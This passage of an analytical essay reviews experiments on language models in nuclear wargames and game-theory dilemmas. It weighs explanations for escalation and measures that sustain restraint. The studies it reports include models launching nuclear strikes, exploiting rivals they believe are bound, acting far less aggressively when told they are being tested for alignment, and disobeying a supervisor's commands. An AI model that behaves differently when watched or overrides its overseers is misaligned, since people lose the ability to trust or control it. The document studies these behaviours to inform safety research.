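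Opus made a different mistake when the game was tied. It chose level 8 and accepted a possible tie to avoid what it called "gratuitous escalation", apparently without noticing that level 9 would win. Opus risked missing its goal because of an aversion to nuclear use, while the models that always launched showed no sign of such an aversion even when restraint had no downside.

The prompt does encourage a launch in other ways. It calls the exercise an academic simulation, leaves the victims out of the story and ends with a warning that Alpha is armed and may choose level 10. Touchent didn't vary any of these features or the goal. The experiment is therefore good for comparing models under the same pressure, but it can't show how much of that pressure came from each part of the prompt.

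### A threshold that pressure can overcome

Payne suggests that safety training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If raters prefer diplomatic answers, the model may learn to avoid escalation even when escalation would win a game. Payne thinks this creates a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, and that a model crosses it when the only alternative is certain defeat. He calls such models "conditional pacifists with residual constraints". The "residual constraints" refer to GPT-5.2's two all-out nuclear wars, in which it chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

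Panda and Reddie describe a hypothesis that human feedback makes models more prone to escalate. Payne argues nearly the reverse, that the feedback restrains a model until the pressure becomes too great.

The best evidence that instruction and safety training reduces escalation comes from the eight-nation simulation by Rivera and colleagues. GPT-4 took no nuclear actions in the neutral scenario, while the version without this training took about 20 per simulation. Both versions first learned from the same text, so that text alone can't explain the difference. But the later training also teaches a model to follow instructions and stay in a role, so some of the reduction may have come from GPT-4 playing the game more sensibly.

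Touchent reports that several models, especially Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. This fits the idea of a threshold, although changing the description was enough to cross it, without any added pressure. Chupilkin's experiment shows that a description can also make a model more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average willingness to start a war fell from 26.8 out of 100 to 0.1 when it was told at the start of the prompt that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The smallest fall among the 20 models was 5.4 points.

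Opus follows the threshold pattern most closely, since in Touchent's English scenarios it launched only when it would otherwise lose. GPT-5.2, the model that Payne's hypothesis is about, showed no threshold in the same game. Claude Haiku 4.5 launched less often when losing (10 per cent) than when level (33 per cent), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The hypothesis has other problems. Safety training should make concessions attractive, yet none of Payne's models made one. Anthropic and Google also train their models on judgements about good and bad answers, but Claude and Gemini escalated with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's decision to stop at 950 in one game is weak evidence of a trained limit, because the scoring gave little extra for going to 1000. Its choice of 725 in the other game did give up more, however.

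Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that the training caused GPT-5.2's restraint, and that differences in the underlying model could have caused it instead. Restraint is also possible without safety training. Elbaum and Panter chose a small model without safety training because they expected it to escalate often, and they still reduced escalation with simple changes to the set-up.

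### Crossing goal, menu and model

Among the game's features, a goal that discourages compromise is the best-supported cause of escalation. Such a goal was associated with nuclear war in a free-text game, and models rarely recommended nuclear use from the benchmark's menu when they had nothing to win. The menu is the weakest of the four explanations, except where it leaves out bargains that models would otherwise propose. Training text clearly influences what models do in particular roles and languages, but there is little direct evidence that writing on nuclear strategy causes escalation. Later training probably accounts for much of the difference between models, and a fixed threshold describes some of them poorly.

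These judgements rest mostly on comparisons between studies that differ in many ways at once. League and Dawson propose a more controlled test that uses one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Half the games would have a specified goal, and half would let the players set their own. Within each half, players would choose actions from a menu in some games and write them as free text in others. They estimate that the test would take a few hundred runs.

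The same experiment could test all four explanations with two additions. One is a third kind of goal, to resolve the dispute without a war, which would separate the effect of having any goal from the effect of having an aggressive one. The other is a wider range of models, including an open model before and after its safety training. With three kinds of goal and two kinds of move, each model would play under six conditions.

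| Explanation | What the results should look like if it is right |
|---|---|
| Goal of winning | Telling a player to settle the dispute on its own terms raises nuclear use with a menu and without one, in most models |
| Menu that invites action | A menu raises nuclear use even when players set their own aims |
| Training text | Renaming the countries or changing the language of analysis alters nuclear use, although the rules stay the same |
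| Safety training | The model escalates less after the training than before it, and the gap narrows when restraint means defeat |

The menu and free-text versions would have to allow the same moves, including an offer to settle. Otherwise, differences in the results could come from the bargains available rather than the format of the moves. Each model should also face the same scripted rival, since a model that seems aggressive may only be responding to an aggressive opponent. Fixed rules should decide what each move achieves, because an AI referee's rulings can themselves change outcomes. People who don't know which condition a game belongs to should classify the free-text moves and record who used nuclear weapons first separately from who used them at all.

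If nuclear use rises from 20 per cent of games without an aggressive goal to 50 per cent with one, an experimenter would need about 40 games per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Checking whether a menu makes the goal's effect 30 percentage points larger would take about 80 games per condition. League and Dawson's four conditions would then require 320 games, in line with their estimate, and the six conditions would require 480 for each model.

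Researchers already run experiments of this size. Chupilkin tested all 32 combinations of five features of a war, ten times per model, with and without the sentence about alignment. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland that crosses eight models with three languages and four kinds of prompt, including one that primes the players for coercion. The game has produced 3,615 records. Six models play in each game, so a model's moves may partly depend on which other models are playing.

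## What makes restraint last?

Designers can make an agent's restraint more durable either by changing the game so that attacking first is less advantageous, or by changing the agent so that it holds back even when attacking would benefit it.

### A penalty for attacking first

In a single round with the payoffs used earlier, each side gets 3 for peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim 0. Attacking is the better choice whatever the rival does. Now suppose A and B sign an agreement that deducts 3 points from whichever attacks first, or from both if they attack in the same round.

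| Agreement binds both | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

With the penalty, attacking alone brings 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from peace. If the other side attacks, attacking too brings −2, while holding back brings 0. Holding back is therefore each side's best choice whatever the other does, so the two sides don't have to trust each other, only whoever collects the penalty.

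If the agreement binds only A, B's payoffs go back to what they were:

| Agreement binds only A | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 0 | −2, 1 |

A still does best to hold back. B knows this and attacks, so A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got with no agreement. A could protect itself by insisting that nobody pays when both sides attack. It could then attack too and get 1. But if the same exemption applied to an agreement that bound both sides, the game would become a stag hunt, and peace would again depend on trust.

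Imperfect enforcement can still deter attacks. With a penalty of 3, attacking alone is no longer worthwhile once the enforcer punishes more than two-thirds of attacks, and a larger penalty would lower that threshold. Finding an enforcer that a successful attacker can't ignore is harder, and Fearon's gunslingers had no such enforcer.

An agreement about which AI systems an army may use would be harder still to enforce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no current method can verify whether a model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. An agreement that penalises attacks avoids this problem because the enforcer only has to observe what the agent does.

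### Dilemmas made from AI risks

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested agreements and other measures on invented dilemmas. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out the 604 that involved several parties acting strategically and matched each to one or more of six standard games. It then wrote a story with payoffs for each match, graded the results and kept 1,535 of 1,816. The stories kept include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. As a check, two of the researchers tried to identify the game in 30 stories without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed with each other on 26.

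In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster deployment.

Cobben and colleagues had fifteen models each play both sides of every story, and the two choices together produced the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases. The rate was 77 per cent in chicken, 57 per cent in the stag hunt and 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Both copies defected in another 32 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, so in most of the remaining fifth one copy exploited the other. Results varied widely by model, with Opus reaching mutual cooperation in 98 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent and Grok in 2 per cent.

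The researchers then added a sentence or two to the prompt describing one of five measures: a message from the other side, a contract, a contract with penalties, a side payment or a mediator's advice. They tried four wordings of each on six models. All five measures helped on average. The mediator added 31 percentage points to a baseline of 62 per cent, while the contract without penalties added only 3.

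The wording explains much of that gap. In the contract version, the prompt says that the other party has signed a binding agreement to cooperate, but it doesn't bind the model itself. This is the one-sided case from the worked example, seen from B's position. In chicken, each copy was told that the other would give way, so both drove on more often. Mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with the contract, and to 26 per cent with a message in which the other side said it would swerve.

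If those contracts had been real, neither copy could have driven on. The 38 per cent figure therefore measures how readily models exploit a rival they believe is bound, and is weak evidence about contracts that bind both sides. The penalty version binds both sides, so it is the closest match to the worked example.

The mediator succeeded with a prompt that names the socially best action and says that a respected, independent expert recommends it, so the model only had to take good advice. A mediator who recommended attacking might be just as persuasive, which an experimenter could easily test.

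### Agreements that every player must accept

In *CoopEval*, the agents had to design their own agreements. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the contract version, each player proposed payments that depended on what everyone did. The players voted, and the winning contract took effect only if all of them accepted it. The table gives the average payoff, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

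| Measure | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Changing partners who can see each other's record | 23 to 32 |
| Repetition with the same partner and an unknown end | 59 |
| Mediator | 70 |
| Contract | 80 |

Contracts did far better here than in Cobben and colleagues' test, probably largely because everyone had to accept them, though the games and models also differ. Earlier theoretical work cited in *CoopEval* showed that payments promised by one side alone don't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

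Players could also hand their decision over to the mediator, and they knew in advance what it would do. Suppose it holds back for both players if both delegate, and attacks on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than attacking. With the payoffs above, a player whose rival delegates gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by attacking, while a player whose rival acts for itself gets the same result either way. But the mediator has to know who has delegated before it acts, and it has to act as fast as an attacker.

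Neither measure guarantees peace, because everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. A contract can also be lopsided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 56 points under contracts, though with a wide margin of error, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Countries at war also often have nothing they can transfer as neatly as points.

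An agreement can also fail by leaving out the move that matters, as the ceasefire in Ricci's game did by allowing nuclear launches.

### Warning before an attack

Advance notice makes an attack less attractive by removing the surprise. If a warned victim can strike in the same round, the attacker gets 1 instead of 5, which is less than it would get from peace.

The GPT-5 agents that proposed announcing attacks one period ahead seem to have recognized this. One suggested the rule "so we both attack together". But the rule works only if the attacker announces its own attack. Chupilkin's games had 34 wars with messages and 52 without. Of the 34 wars with messages, 27 had a single attacker, compared with 25 of the 52 without. Part of that increase is expected, because two attacks are less likely to coincide when attacks are rarer. If copies of each model had chosen independently at that model's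 own attack rate, about 22 of the 34 wars would have had a single attacker. Still, in most of the wars with messages, the victim had held back and got the worst outcome in the game.

A warning system doesn't need the attacker's cooperation. Ricci added one to the last version of the game. It alerted a player to an incoming launch if the player could see an enemy silo at the time. Only two matches used that version, and the alarm never went off in either, so its effect is unknown. The main danger of a warning system, as Schelling described, is that a false alarm could start a war.

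### Making surprise less profitable

An attacker also gains less if its victim can survive a first strike and hit back. If this lowers the payoff for attacking alone from 5 to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Restraint then needs no enforcer, but both sides' forces must be able to survive an attack. If only A's can, B has nothing to gain by striking a peaceful A, but A can still gain by striking B, so B may attack because it expects A to.

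Cobben and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether models respond to this change. They ran the same games again without the stories, so the models saw only a table of payoffs. The figures are the percentage of games in which both copies cooperated. The average covers the 14 models that played both versions.

| | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Stag hunt, story | Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs only | Stag hunt, payoffs only |
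|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 70 | 0 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 31 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | 59 | 3 | 48 |

When models see only the payoffs, they cooperate far more often if defecting alone gains them nothing, as in the stag hunt. When the games come with a story, the difference nearly disappears, and Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperate less in the stag hunt than in the other game. The two games had different stories, and a stag hunt story has to present cooperation as the risky option, which may deter a cautious model. Removing the advantage of striking first may therefore do little to restrain an agent that responds to the story rather than the payoffs.

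The table also shows that Opus's restraint was fragile. It cooperated in nearly every prisoner's dilemma that came with a story about people who could get hurt, but in none without such a story.

### An end that nobody can foresee

Hiding the end date blocks backward induction, and Chupilkin's agents went to war less often when the end was unknown. But a random end date doesn't block it if the players still know the latest possible date. Suppose the game has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each round but can't go past round ten. Both players attack in round ten if they get there. In round nine, peace is worth 3 now plus a 90 per cent chance of 1 later, or 3.9, while attacking alone is worth 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. A player that secretly learns the end date can exploit one that hasn't.

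Models' behaviour also seems to depend more on whether the end is known than on how far away it is. In *CoopEval*, changing the chance of another round from 70 to 90 per cent made little difference to cooperation between fixed partners. An agent like this may keep trusting its rival when the game is about to end and trust has become risky.

### Fifty words in a prompt

Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation simulation, changing the AI player but not the game. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, ran each version ten times, and averaged the escalation scores.

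One change adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. The other three each added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One of these additions summarised research on escalation. The other two required the model to write private thoughts before acting, in one case about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking its rivals, and in the other about ways to de-escalate.

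| Version | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Research summary | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write about de-escalation worked much better than giving it facts about escalation. It eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation in the baseline, or about six across all ten runs. The conflict still grew, but more slowly, and the average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the baseline.

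Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment is too narrow to support that. They meant Mistral to be a hard test, but its baseline score was lower than the 9.8 that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4. They didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. All eight nations received the same instruction, so a restrained nation never faced an unrestrained one.

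Lowering the temperature could also increase escalation. It makes a model pick its most likely choice more often, which helps only if that choice is mild. A model that launches in 60 per cent of runs at a normal temperature might launch in nearly all of them at a very low one.

In Touchent's study, the closest test on newer models, switching from English to Japanese made some models hold back. Across the level and winning scenarios, the three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 runs in English and 5 of 180 in Japanese. When losing, Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of English runs and 43 per cent of Japanese runs, and it usually acknowledged that holding back meant defeat. Language made little difference to the models that nearly always launched, so an instruction of this kind seems to work mainly on models that were already hesitating.

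Direct orders can fail too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites a 2025 study in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Training a model to be peaceful has a deeper effect than prompting it, but a 2024 Carnegie Council article warned that the tendency wouldn't hold for every input, and that a few words of gibberish or a carefully built scenario could be enough to break it. An assigned goal can also undo restraint, as it did in the border-dispute wargame described in War on the Rocks.

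Restraint also has to be very consistent, because small risks add up over a long crisis. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, models gave the same answer in at least four of five runs for only 67 per cent of escalation prompts.

### Restraint that a rival can exploit

If one of these measures works so well that an agent never attacks, its rivals have no reason to pre-empt, but they also learn that they can attack it safely. That may be part of why GPT-5.2 lost to other models in Payne's games without a deadline.

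Cobben and colleagues estimated how much a model loses through restraint by pairing each model's choices with those of the other 14. Opus 4.5 reached the socially best outcome 88 per cent of the time with itself and 67 per cent with others. Its rate fell most in the prisoner's dilemma, by 44 percentage points, because many of its partners defected. Grok, which had almost never cooperated, did 4 points better with others than with itself. The better a model did with its own copy, the more it lost with other partners. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that nearly always succeeds with itself has little room to do better with others, but a policy of restraint that does very well in self-play can still leave an agent exposed to partners that defect.

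Retaliation is the obvious remedy, but it can prolong a conflict that starts by accident. In an endless game with the payoffs above, an agent can safely forgive only one attack in three, so a feud that starts by mistake lasts three rounds on average.

A weak agreement makes this trade-off much easier. Suppose the side that breaks the peace pays a penalty of 1 for each attack, and the side that retaliates pays nothing. An attack on a peaceful rival now brings 4, only 1 more than peace. The penalty is too small to prevent attacks in a single round. But in a repeated game, a rival that forgives a share g of attacks costs the attacker 3(1 − g) in the next round, so attacking doesn't pay as long as

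3(1 − g) ≥ 1, which means g ≤ 2/3

The agreement provides some of the deterrence, so the agents need to retaliate less. Each can now forgive two out of three attacks without encouraging more, and the average feud shortens from three rounds to one and a half.

Enforcement works only if the enforcer can tell the first attack from the reply. The crisis between Arden and Belmar turned violent with an unauthorised shot, and each government could sincerely claim that the other had broken the peace.
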